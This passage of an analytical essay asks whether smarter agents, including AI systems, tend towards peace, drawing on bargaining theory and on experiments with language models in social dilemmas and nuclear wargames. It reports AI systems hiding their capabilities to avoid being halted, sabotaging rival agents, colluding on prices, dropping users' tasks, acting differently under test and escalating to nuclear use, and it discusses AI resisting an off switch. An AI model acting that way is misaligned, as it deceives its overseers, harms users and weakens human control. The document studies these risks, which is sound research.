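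Outside the laboratory, criminologists have long reported that criminals have lower average intelligence than the general population. Poverty, neglect and bad schools may explain part of this difference, since they can both lower test scores and lead people into crime. Conviction records also miss offenders who are never caught. If two groups commit the same number of assaults, but the police solve 40 percent of one group's cases and 20 percent of the other's, the first group will have twice as many convictions.

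Kanazawa and Fontaine suggest that less intelligent men may not fully grasp what the police and courts will do to them. If so, the link between intelligence and restraint depends on punishment, and it would give us no reason to expect restraint from a clever person whom no court could punish.

Some people nevertheless take the link as a hint that very intelligent machines would be peaceful. Sceptics reply that large rockets blow up less often than small ones, but nobody should trust an untested rocket a hundred times larger than any before it. Defenders answer that engineers test large rockets more carefully, but nobody does the same for clever brains, so the link in humans still needs explaining. But there are ordinary explanations. People who do well on tests tend to have better jobs and more to lose from a prison sentence, and neither need be true of a machine.

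*[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation*, a discussion of Jones's study, raises the broader objection that his sample contains only humans, and AI systems need not share our motivations. This seriously weakens any argument from the truck drivers' generosity, which may depend on a human sense of fairness. It is less of a problem for Proto and colleagues' main result, because a machine could also be good at giving up a small gain now for a larger one later. But a player with that skill and no interest in fairness would cooperate only when it gained more by doing so, and with the payoffs from Warwick and a 5 percent chance of another round, it would defect every time.

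## Would smarter agents settle disputes without fighting?

Even agents with no interest in fairness have a reason to avoid war, because war destroys part of what they are fighting over. If both sides can foresee the likely result, they could divide the prize to match it and keep what fighting would have destroyed. Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* what could stop two rational governments from making such a deal. Recent work on war involving AI systems builds on his answer.

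### The bargaining range

Suppose A and B dispute something worth 1. If they go to war, the winner takes all of it, and A wins with probability *p*. Whoever wins, A loses *a* and B loses *b* from the fighting. On average, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. A prefers peace if its share is above *p* − *a*, and B prefers peace if A's share is below *p* + *b*, because B then keeps more than 1 − *p* − *b*. Both therefore prefer a settlement to war if it gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*, which is called the bargaining range.

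If *p* is 0.6 and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so a settlement can give A anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. This range is as wide as the two losses combined, so it exists whenever fighting causes such losses, even if one side is much stronger and both are entirely selfish.

To get his result, Fearon assumes that there is one true value of *p*, that the prize can be divided, and that neither side likes to gamble. He finds these assumptions reasonable for most governments, with Hitler as a possible exception. He sets aside leaders who benefit from war while others bear the losses.

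Both sides must also lose something they value by going to war. Clifton warns in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that some kinds of training could make AGIs (AI systems with broadly human abilities) spiteful. An agent rewarded for beating its opponents instead of for scoring well may learn to sacrifice its own score to hurt them. Because a spiteful agent values its opponent's losses, they offset some of its own losses from war and so narrow the bargaining range, however intelligent the agent is.

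### Disagreeing about who would win

The range disappears if both sides are too confident. Suppose fighting costs each side 0.1. If A puts its chance of winning at 0.8, it will want at least 0.7, and if B puts A's chance at 0.4, it will concede at most 0.5, so they can't agree. No deal is possible when A's estimate of its own chance exceeds B's estimate of it by more than 0.2, the sum of their costs.

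Smarter agents could avoid some wars by judging their odds of winning better. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would reach the same estimate of those odds, so a disagreement must come from secrets or from poor reasoning. He suspects that poor reasoning may matter more. Leaders who thought their opponents had secret strengths would become less confident of winning when an opponent refused to back down, but he knew of no clear case of this in an international crisis.

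Smarter agents might still disagree with agents unlike themselves about who would win a war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein considers AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with ours. Humans and AI systems have never fought a war, and a score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of a system's chance of winning one. The two sides may also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who assume that AI will always be obedient may think they are almost certain to win, and so offer the other side almost nothing. Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and wargames that include AI systems.

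### Secrets and bluffing

Two sides that agree on the odds can still go to war if one doesn't know how much war would cost the other. Suppose *p* is 0.6 and war would cost A 0.1, but A thinks it equally likely that war would cost B 0.1 or 0.35. If A demands 0.7, B will accept either way. If A demands 0.95, B will accept if its cost is 0.35, since war would then be worth only 0.05 to it, but will fight if its cost is 0.1. The larger demand is worth 0.725 to A on average (half of 0.95 plus half of 0.5), which is more than 0.7, so a rational A makes it and accepts an even chance of war.

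B can't prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, since Germany's leaders already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". To be believed, a government has to do something that a bluffer wouldn't risk, such as mobilizing its army, and this can make war more likely. Telling the truth can also weaken a government's military position. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan knew much better than Russia how well the Japanese army could fight, but it couldn't explain how it planned to win without spoiling the plan.

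Intelligence could make disputes easier or harder to settle without fighting, because it makes agents better both at spotting bluffs and at bluffing. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports on language models in simulated nuclear crises. At low levels of escalation, the actions of Anthropic's model Claude matched its signals 84 percent of the time. At middle levels, 70 percent of the time it went further than it had signalled. An opponent who had learned to trust its signals early on would often have underestimated how far it would go as the crisis grew more dangerous.

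AI systems may eventually be able to offer proof. Clifton suggests that two of them could copy themselves and let the copies inspect each other. The copies would report back only what the two sides need for a deal, so neither side would have to expose its weaknesses. Sometimes being able to prove their strength is enough to make agents reveal it. The strongest agents gain by proving their strength, so others can infer that anyone who stays silent is weaker. The next strongest then gain by proving theirs, and so on.

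Clifton also gives reasons why this might fail. AI systems may be able to start a war before they can inspect each other. A system that takes the time to make itself transparent may fall behind a rival that doesn't. And an agent's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that only a long simulation that uses a lot of computing power could reveal it.

Some agents will also have good reason to hide how capable they are. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026) models humans who would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If such systems are not too common, they all hide their ability whenever they lose less by hiding than the value of continuing to run times the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 100 and tests catch 60 percent of those that hide, they hide whenever they would lose less than 40 by doing so. A system with good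 goals would hide too if it valued continuing, so hiding would not show which systems were dangerous.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides that know everything about each other may still fight if one can't trust the other to keep a deal. Fearon illustrates this commitment problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Unlike a raided village, a dead gunslinger can't retaliate, so expecting to meet again doesn't deter either of them from shooting.

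A large advantage from striking first creates the same problem between states. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does, and each side loses 0.1 of the value of the disputed prize by fighting. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A gets at most 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Being smarter doesn't change this, and it could make the problem worse if it improves first strikes. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022) warn in *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence by making it easier to find and destroy launch sites.

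A shift in power can also lead to war. Suppose A and B have something worth 1 to divide today and something else worth 1 tomorrow. A war today would settle both, and A would win it with probability *p*₁. If they don't fight today, A's chance of winning a war rises to *p*₂ tomorrow.

- If B fights today, it can expect 2(1 − *p*₁) − *b*.
- If A gives B everything today, B gets 1. Tomorrow A will offer only what war would then be worth to B, which is 1 − *p*₂ − *b*. B's total is 2 − *p*₂ − *b*.

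B therefore does better by fighting today, even if A offers it everything today, when *p*₂ is greater than 2*p*₁, meaning that A's chance of winning will soon more than double. For example, if *p*₁ is 0.3, *p*₂ is 0.7 and *b* is 0.1, B expects 1.3 from war and 1.2 from peace.

The war is still wasteful. If war costs A 0.1 as well, A expects 0.5 from it. If A could bind itself to let B have everything today and 0.4 tomorrow, B would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6, so both would do better than by fighting. But by tomorrow B will settle for 0.2, so A will have no reason to keep a promise of 0.4.

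This calculation assumes that neither side likes to gamble, that both care as much about tomorrow as about today, and that A makes the final offer. It also assumes that war costs B the same on either day, that war tomorrow would still be worth something to B, and that no agreement they make today can stop the shift in power.

Looking further ahead helped the two villages keep the peace, but in Fearon's own model, which has endless rounds, it makes this kind of war more likely. That is worrying if smarter agents look further ahead. Suppose A's chance of winning starts at 0.3, and war would do B damage worth a tenth of everything at stake. If B cares half as much about each round as about the one before, it attacks only if A's chance is about to jump above 0.7. If B cares nine-tenths as much, a jump to 0.35 is enough.

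Fearon thinks German leaders were more willing to risk war in 1914 because they feared Russia's growing strength. Goldstein expects a similar problem between humans and AI systems, whose abilities may improve suddenly. Gradual shifts leave more room for bargaining, so he suggests capping improvements. He also points out that some compromises would shift power. Accepting an off switch would weaken an AI, and letting an AI improve itself would weaken humans relative to it. Finland faced a similar choice in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded some small islands. The Finns refused, partly because they couldn't trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war.

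In Mohseni's model, humans can halt the development of more capable AI instead of attacking. Halting may waste gains that both sides could have shared, and a binding promise from the AI would prevent this. But the promise would have to hold against a system that might later outwit whoever enforces it, so Mohseni argues for building such safeguards while humans can still halt the process. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines the same problem between countries. If AI were about to give the United States a decisive advantage, the country could try to reassure its rivals by sending costly signals of its intentions, or by taking steps that would make it hard or impossible to overrun them. However intelligent the agents are, the stronger side will gain by breaking its word, so intelligence helps only if it leads to better ways of making promises binding.

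### Goods that cannot be divided

Fearon thinks the least convincing explanation for war is that some things can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne, which France and Prussia quarreled over before going to war in 1870. He argues that the side that doesn't get its way can usually accept money or a concession on another issue instead. The two sides can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families have done with construction contracts.

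Smarter agents might think of more such arrangements, but drawing lots brings back the commitment problem. Suppose A and B agree to a lottery that gives A a 0.6 chance of the throne. If A loses the lottery, it has nothing, while war would still be worth 0.5 to it. Clifton makes the same point about a holy site that two countries want, where the loser has no reason to accept the result unless something binds it to.

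### Reading each other's code

The villages in the prisoner's dilemma raided each other because they played only once and had no way to commit to peace. Computer programs that can read each other's code might do better. Suppose each village leaves its decision to a program that keeps the peace if the other village's program is identical to it, and raids otherwise. Each village then gets 3. A village that switches to a different program will be raided and get at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Game theorists call this a program equilibrium.

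The rule is fragile because one extra space makes two programs different. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), some later designs cooperate if they can prove that the other program will, and others simulate it to find out. But in a 2013 tournament, analysing an opponent's code worked so badly that the top programs ignored their opponents' code.

Language models are much better at this. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) showed models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model was right about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent when meaningless strings replaced all the names in the code.

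Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had a model write programs for two games, with instructions to be cooperative, deceptive or purely selfish. The deceptive versions did not do much better than their opponents. But when they simulated a population in which successful types spread, the selfish type took over completely in one game. In the other, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could last. Reading code made cooperation possible but did not guarantee it. The programs were also short and far easier to read than the neural network that wrote them. A real AI system would have to prove that it will run the program it has shown.

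The villages could also agree to a binding contract that makes a raider pay its victim 3. Keeping the peace then becomes the better choice whatever the neighbour does, as it did under the king's fine. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several such arrangements on language models. Contracts worked best, along with mediators, which choose for any player who lets them. The experiment enforced the contracts automatically, but elsewhere contracts need something like a court. Clifton suggests that two AI systems could instead build a new system whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

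### Threats and rival commitments

The tools that make promises believable also make threats believable. Suppose an extortionist demands 4 from a victim and threatens to destroy something worth 10 to the victim, which would cost the extortionist 1. If the extortionist can't commit itself to carrying out the threat, the victim has no reason to believe it, because carrying it out after a refusal would gain the extortionist nothing. If it can commit itself, most victims will pay. But suppose three in ten refuse, perhaps because they have committed themselves never to pay. The extortionist still gains an average of 2.5 per threat made, while the two sides together lose an average of 3.3 per threat made from the threats it carries out.

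Clifton warns that more credible commitments could increase the total losses from conflict in this way. Similarly, *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) describes how a commitment that strengthens deterrence can force a state to fight if deterrence fails. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists extortion and mistaken commitments among the risks from AI agents, and suggests limiting the agents' ability to make binding commitments.

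Two sides can also make commitments that clash. Take the dispute in which A's share can lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Each side can stay flexible or bind itself in advance, A to take no less than 0.68 and B to give no more than 0.52. If both stay flexible, A gets 0.6. If both bind themselves, they fight. A's payoffs are:

| | B stays flexible | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays flexible** | 0.60 | 0.52 |
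| **A binds itself** | 0.68 | 0.50 (war) |

A gains 0.08 by binding itself if B stays flexible, and loses 0.02 if B also binds itself. A should therefore bind itself unless it thinks B is more than 80 percent likely to do the same, and the same goes for B. If each thinks the other is 50 percent likely to bind itself, both will, and they will go to war.

Neither side has made a mistake in reasoning, so greater intelligence would not prevent this war. Each has to choose before it knows what the other has done, and waiting to find out gives the other a chance to commit first. Clifton suggests that agents could agree in advance to bargain again if their commitments clash. Another proposal is to make an AI treat threats to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, as seriously as threats against what its overseers value. Carrying out a threat would then do little damage.

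If war breaks out, both sides may want to limit it. Human armies have often stopped at a border or a coastline, or refrained from using gas, because each side expected the other to do the same. Goldstein worries that AI systems may have no cities or civilians of their own, and so less reason to spare ours. Their data centres may also stand inside human cities. He suggests giving AI systems a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

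### What peace gives a very weak side

A deal that both sides prefer to war can leave one of them with almost nothing. Suppose A would win a war over a prize worth 1 with probability 0.99, but would suffer losses of 0.01. War is worth 0.98 to A, so B can expect at most 0.02 from a peaceful settlement. If B's losses from war would be 0.01 or more, B couldn't gain by fighting even if A offered it nothing. Goldstein limits his analysis to AI systems of roughly human-level power because bargaining models explain little about extreme inequality, where the stronger side may not negotiate at all.

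Mohseni calculates how much an AI that doesn't care about humans would be willing to leave them. It would give up at most the fraction of its output that depends on human help, plus the fraction humans could destroy if talks failed. If those are 15 and 5 percent, humans can get at most 20 percent of the resources. If the AI stops needing human help, the limit falls to 5 percent. If its output then grows tenfold while the damage humans can do stays the same, the limit falls to 0.5 percent. Humans could end up with less than they had before AI existed even if there is no war.

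Humans might still live well on a small share of a vastly larger economy. Mohseni agrees that growth would shrink the share needed to satisfy them, but replies that growth gives an AI that doesn't care about humans no reason to provide it. He also accepts that humans would lose nothing if the AI could get all it wanted without taking anything of theirs. This seems unlikely if the AI's goals are open-ended, because it could always use more land, energy and materials, including those that humans need.

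## Do more capable AI systems cooperate more?

Bargaining theory describes what selfish, rational agents could do, but researchers can observe how actual AI systems behave by having them play social games. These experiments are the most direct test of premise 3, that the cause of human peace would also act on AI systems.

Most recent tests use language models, which are programs that developers train to predict text from an enormous number of examples, then train further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Researchers describe the rules of a game to the model in writing and ask for a move. They ask many times because the same question can get different answers. In a repeated game, they include the results of earlier rounds in the next question.

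### An early result with two answers

Before language models could play such games, researchers at the AI company DeepMind trained much simpler agents for *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017). Each agent had a small neural network that learned by trial and error to collect as much reward as it could. In a game called Gathering, two agents collected apples, and either could fire a beam at the other. Two hits temporarily removed the victim and left all the apples to the attacker. In Wolfpack, two wolves chased a prey animal, and a capture brought more reward if both wolves were nearby.

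Larger networks attacked more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues think this is because different skills were hard to learn in each game. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so extra capacity helped agents learn to attack. In Wolfpack, coordinating with a partner is harder than hunting alone, so extra capacity helped them learn to cooperate.

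Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, hitting a rival benefits the attacker only later, when it has the apples to itself. But when apples were very plentiful, even the patient agents didn't learn to attack. These networks were tiny by today's standards, but the study is a good reason to doubt that ability has the same effect on cooperation in every setting.

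### Reasoning and free-riding

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) is the best-known evidence that smarter language models cooperate less. One of its tests was a public goods game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma for groups. Four players each decide whether to put their points into a shared pot, which the experimenters double and divide equally among all four. Suppose each player has 100 points. If everyone contributes, each ends up with 200. If one player contributes nothing, that player ends up with 250 and the others with 150 each. If nobody contributes, each still has 100. In a single round, a player always does better by contributing nothing.

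OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no built-in reasoning stage, contributed in 96 of 100 trials. The same company's reasoning model o1 contributed in 20. Li and Shirado made the same comparison for three other developers:

| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma: without | with | Public goods: without | with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 95% | 16% | 96% | 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96% | 3% | 100% | 2% |
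| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 3% | 0% | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 100% | 96% | 99% | 93% |

Models cooperated less with reasoning in every row, but the size of the drop varied greatly. Claude barely changed, and DeepSeek's model seldom cooperated even without reasoning. Claude with reasoning cooperated far more than DeepSeek's V3 without it, so how a developer trained its model seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the model reasoned.

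GPT-4o and o1 differ in other ways too, so Li and Shirado also varied the amount of reasoning within GPT-4o. When they had it break the decision into 15 steps, its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 to 33 percent. This is better evidence that reasoning itself reduced cooperation, but GPT-4o wrote the steps. In the example the researchers describe, the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which steers the model towards a selfish answer.

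The researchers then put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of only o1 earned 740. In evenly mixed groups, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95 percent of the time and o1 20 percent, and the group's overall rate ended below 50 percent. o1 became more cooperative when grouped with GPT-4o, but GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more than o1's rose. Within mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by benefiting from its contributions while contributing less.

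The students who scored high on reasoning tests, by contrast, sustained cooperation in long games. But those students knew how likely another round was. With the payoffs in the 100-point example, cooperation can last under the grim trigger formula if the chance of another round is at least (250 − 200)/(250 − 100), or one third. The models' prompt described future interactions only as "uncertain", so they couldn't work out whether cooperation was worthwhile.

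In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) added rewards and punishments. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, only one of which let members reward or punish each other. The experimenters multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and divided them among its members. Agents in the group with rewards and punishments could then spend one token to give another member one token or take three away.

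| Player | Average contribution (of 20 tokens) | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier, similar experiment | 18.3 | Near 0% by the end |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% |

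The reasoning models contributed less than the others on average. Yet o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, whereas GPT-4o contributed less when it reasoned in more steps. The high-effort result comes from a single run, and those agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Still, it suggests that more reasoning may not always have the same effect on cooperation.

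People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment removes four tokens in total from the two of them. Rewarding therefore wastes less, but it may do less to deter a determined free-rider.

In other experiments, stronger models cooperated more. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues describe a 2024 simulation called GovSim, in which agents drew on a shared resource. The smaller models consistently used it up despite good intentions. Restraint there takes planning, which may be why the larger models did better. What agents can observe also affects how much they cooperate. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites work by Gallego in which agents cooperated significantly more when they received four measures of how the group was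 doing instead of a single reward score. Some agents also found ways to raise those measures without making anyone better off.

### When the rules make cooperation pay

By 2026, nearly all models defected in games played once, so the gap between reasoning and non-reasoning models had largely disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, a small Qwen model and the much older GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o cooperated much, about half the time in most games.

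The researchers had told each model to maximize its own points, which complicates the apparent decline in cooperation as models improve. Under that instruction, defecting is the correct answer in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so it is evidence that a model can follow instructions. In Li and Shirado's study, GPT-4o had cooperated 95 percent of the time in the prisoner's dilemma. The two studies used different prompts and payoffs, which shows how much the set-up alone can change a single model's behavior.

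The models' behavior when the rules made cooperation profitable is more informative. In the table below, 0 percent is what players earn when everyone defects and 100 percent is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

| Rules | Average earnings | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
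| One game, nothing added | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated games with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| New partners, with their past moves visible | 32% | Not tested |
| The same, with more history about past partners | 23% | Not tested |
| A mediator that can play for those who let it | 70% | 100% |
| Binding contracts | 80% | 100% |

With no rules added to the game, competition between models eliminated the little cooperation there was. Under the other rules in the last column, competition increased cooperation, because the models that cooperated reliably earned more and spread. GPT-4o, the most cooperative model when the game was played once, earned the least with repetition, mediators and contracts. Gemini 3 Flash earned about the same with and without reasoning.

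Like the high-scoring students, the newer models cooperated mainly when it benefited them, but not consistently. When partners changed every round, models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no history. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, whereas an agent weighing the future carefully would cooperate less.

### Agents with conflicting jobs

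Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) provides the clearest evidence that newer models handle conflict better. In each run, three copies of one Claude model had four hours to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, so they could not all succeed. At first, none knew the others existed.

Every model that Anthropic tested soon treated the other agents as deliberate obstacles and began to sabotage them. Agents locked each other's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. In most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the fight ended by force or never ended, but in 98 percent of runs with Mythos 5, all three agents accepted a truce. Agents often apologized, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to decide.

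That is a large improvement, but more capable models didn't always cooperate more. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the results, ranks Sonnet 5 second in truces, ahead of Mythos Preview. Anthropic observed that its Mythos models often locked out their rivals before settling, because they were also better at sabotage. It concluded that "coordination doesn't naturally emerge from stronger intelligence". The agents in each run were also copies of one model with similar powers, so the results don't show how Mythos 5 would treat a weaker system or one from another company.

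A truce between agents can also harm other people. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a performance contest between the three programming languages, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. In another of Anthropic's experiments, between three and eight agents sold the same product, each trying to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Real customers would have paid higher prices as a result.

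Copies of the same model also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, Anthropic's agents all settled on the same strategy and defected simultaneously. When agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of their 2.4 million requests.

In an experiment with competing AI agents, mixing different models and letting them learn made overloads worse when capacity was scarce, but nearly eliminated them when it was plentiful. Suppose 100 agents have split into two groups of 50, and each group tends to act together. Either group would overload a system that can serve 40 agents, but the two could take turns using a system that can serve 60.

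### Teams with one goal

Agents that all want the same result have no reason to defect, but they still have to divide the work, share what they know and avoid undoing each other's efforts. Newer models are much better at this than older ones. In Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options. The facts that all four knew pointed to the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 percent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 percent for groups of other Claude models. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the weaker groups were failing to share information or to listen.

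Teams of AI agents have also grown quickly. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an earlier project in which 16 agents wrote 100,000 lines of code for a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at Anthropic that took 28.7 hours in November to produce a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2.

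The agents had a lot of help. One agent gave assignments to the other 999. They received a list of 60 statements to prove, some results from an earlier proof, and a shared database in which to claim tasks and leave notes. A program checked every proof they submitted. Martin reports that in the earlier project, agents lost track of what others had done and stopped collaborating effectively until they got a platform that tracked this for them. Organization therefore mattered as well as ability, much as it did for people.

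The 1,000 agents show that AI systems can now cooperate on a very large scale when nobody gains by cheating, but not what would happen if each agent worked for a different owner. AI systems also sometimes fail to cooperate even when they have no temptation to cheat. In Tewolde and colleagues' tests of the stag hunt, a game where players do best by cooperating as long as their partners do too, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to settle on the better outcome.

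Agents will probably get better at teamwork because developers want them to. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that as tasks get longer, the gains from splitting them among several agents will become too large to ignore. If so, cooperation and capability will rise together, but the cause could be training in teamwork rather than greater capability. The same training could make a company's or an army's agents more effective against its rivals.

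### Simulated wars

Models have looked much less peaceful when researchers had them run simulated countries. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and all of them escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons, although peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models, including the reasoning models o1 and o3-mini.

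*AI Arms and Influence*, from February 2026, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 nuclear crisis games. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once.

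GPT-5.2 changed the most when a game had a deadline. It was restrained and lost every game without a deadline, but won 75 percent of the games with one. Its typical peak of escalation also rose from 175 to 900, on a scale where 450 is the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 is all-out war. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it look peaceful. The scenarios with deadlines also differed in other ways, so the deadline may not fully explain the change. Every game ended with a winner and a loser, which gave the models little reason to seek a settlement that benefited both sides.

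The wording of a scenario can also have a large effect. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight models into a crisis over Greenland, and all eight escalated more when the description emphasized coercion. In November 2026, Fitoussi ran a small, informal test, described in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, that asked models whether to launch a strike that would save 1,000 of their own civilians but kill 1,000 of the enemy's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy was Chinese, 21 when it came from an invented country and none when it was American. The larger Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A model's willingness to fight can evidently depend on a country's name, which has nothing to do with the model's intelligence.

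These studies used different scenarios and scoring, so they can't show whether newer models are more warlike than older ones, but they do show that escalation has persisted across several generations of models. Nobody has explained well why models escalate. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a wargame in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries, and concludes "We don't know" about the cause. Models may be copying the dramatic crises in novels and histories, following hints in the prompt, or calculating that escalation wins.

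### What the games measure

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a capable model may recognize it and repeat the standard answer, which is to defect. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that their models did best in the prisoner's dilemma partly because it was so common in their training text. Li and Shirado avoided telling their models that a game was repeated because the models might have read how to play it. One way to test for recall is to keep the familiar story but change the payoffs so that cooperating is always better. A model that still defected would be repeating a learned answer. Recall probably doesn't fully explain how models play, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their game as a narrative and changed its numbers, and Llama still mostly cooperated while o1-mini still mostly did not.

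Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) gives this result in its title. Good behaviour in a test would then be less reassuring, though bad behaviour could also be less alarming if a model treats an obvious game as a game.

Another weakness is the lack of real stakes. The students in the human experiments played for money they could spend, but a model can't spend its points, and no one dies in a simulated war. Anthropic's conflicts over the program are more realistic in this respect, because the agents took real actions on real software and had a task to finish. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, adds that if a language model also decides what happens after each move in a wargame, its habits can make a crisis escalate. He thinks wargames can expose a model's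 failures but can't show that it is safe to use. Models are in any case more likely to advise on nuclear weapons than to control them. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), which announced a new test of models on nuclear policy, notes that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

There is also too little evidence to establish a trend for the newest models. The controlled experiments with public goods games and prisoner's dilemmas used models released in 2024 and 2025. The November 2026 results come from Fitoussi's informal test and from a team whose members shared a goal, and neither measures whether rivals cooperate.

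The hardest problem to get around is that each new model differs from the last in training as well as ability. Mythos 5 may make truces because it foresees where a fight will lead, or because Anthropic trained it to behave well. OpenAI trained o1 to solve problems with correct answers, so its selfish play may also reflect its training rather than its ability, if it treated the game as another such problem. A developer could separate the two explanations by testing models of several sizes before and after the training that shapes their conduct. If the larger models made peace more often even before that training, premise 3 would be much better supported.

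## Does greater intelligence change what an agent wants?

Experiments have not settled premise 3, so much of the debate over it is philosophical. It concerns whether becoming smarter gives an agent better goals or only better ways of reaching the goals it already has.

People who fear advanced AI usually take the second view and rely on the orthogonality thesis, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2012 claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means only the ability to achieve one's goals, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligence, a mind vastly smarter than any human, that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible and turns everything, including us, into paperclips.

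### Possible or likely?

People use the orthogonality thesis to make two different claims. One is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. The other is that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice, so you can't infer anything about whether an AI is kind from how intelligent it is.

Suppose developers build 1,000 simple systems and 1,000 highly intelligent ones. 500 of the simple systems and 990 of the intelligent ones care about people, and the rest want only paperclips. A highly intelligent system can then have either goal, but the intelligent systems care about people far more often than the simple ones do. The argument from history needs only a tendency of this sort, so the mere possibility of a highly intelligent paperclip maker doesn't refute it, although ten of them could still do a great deal of damage.

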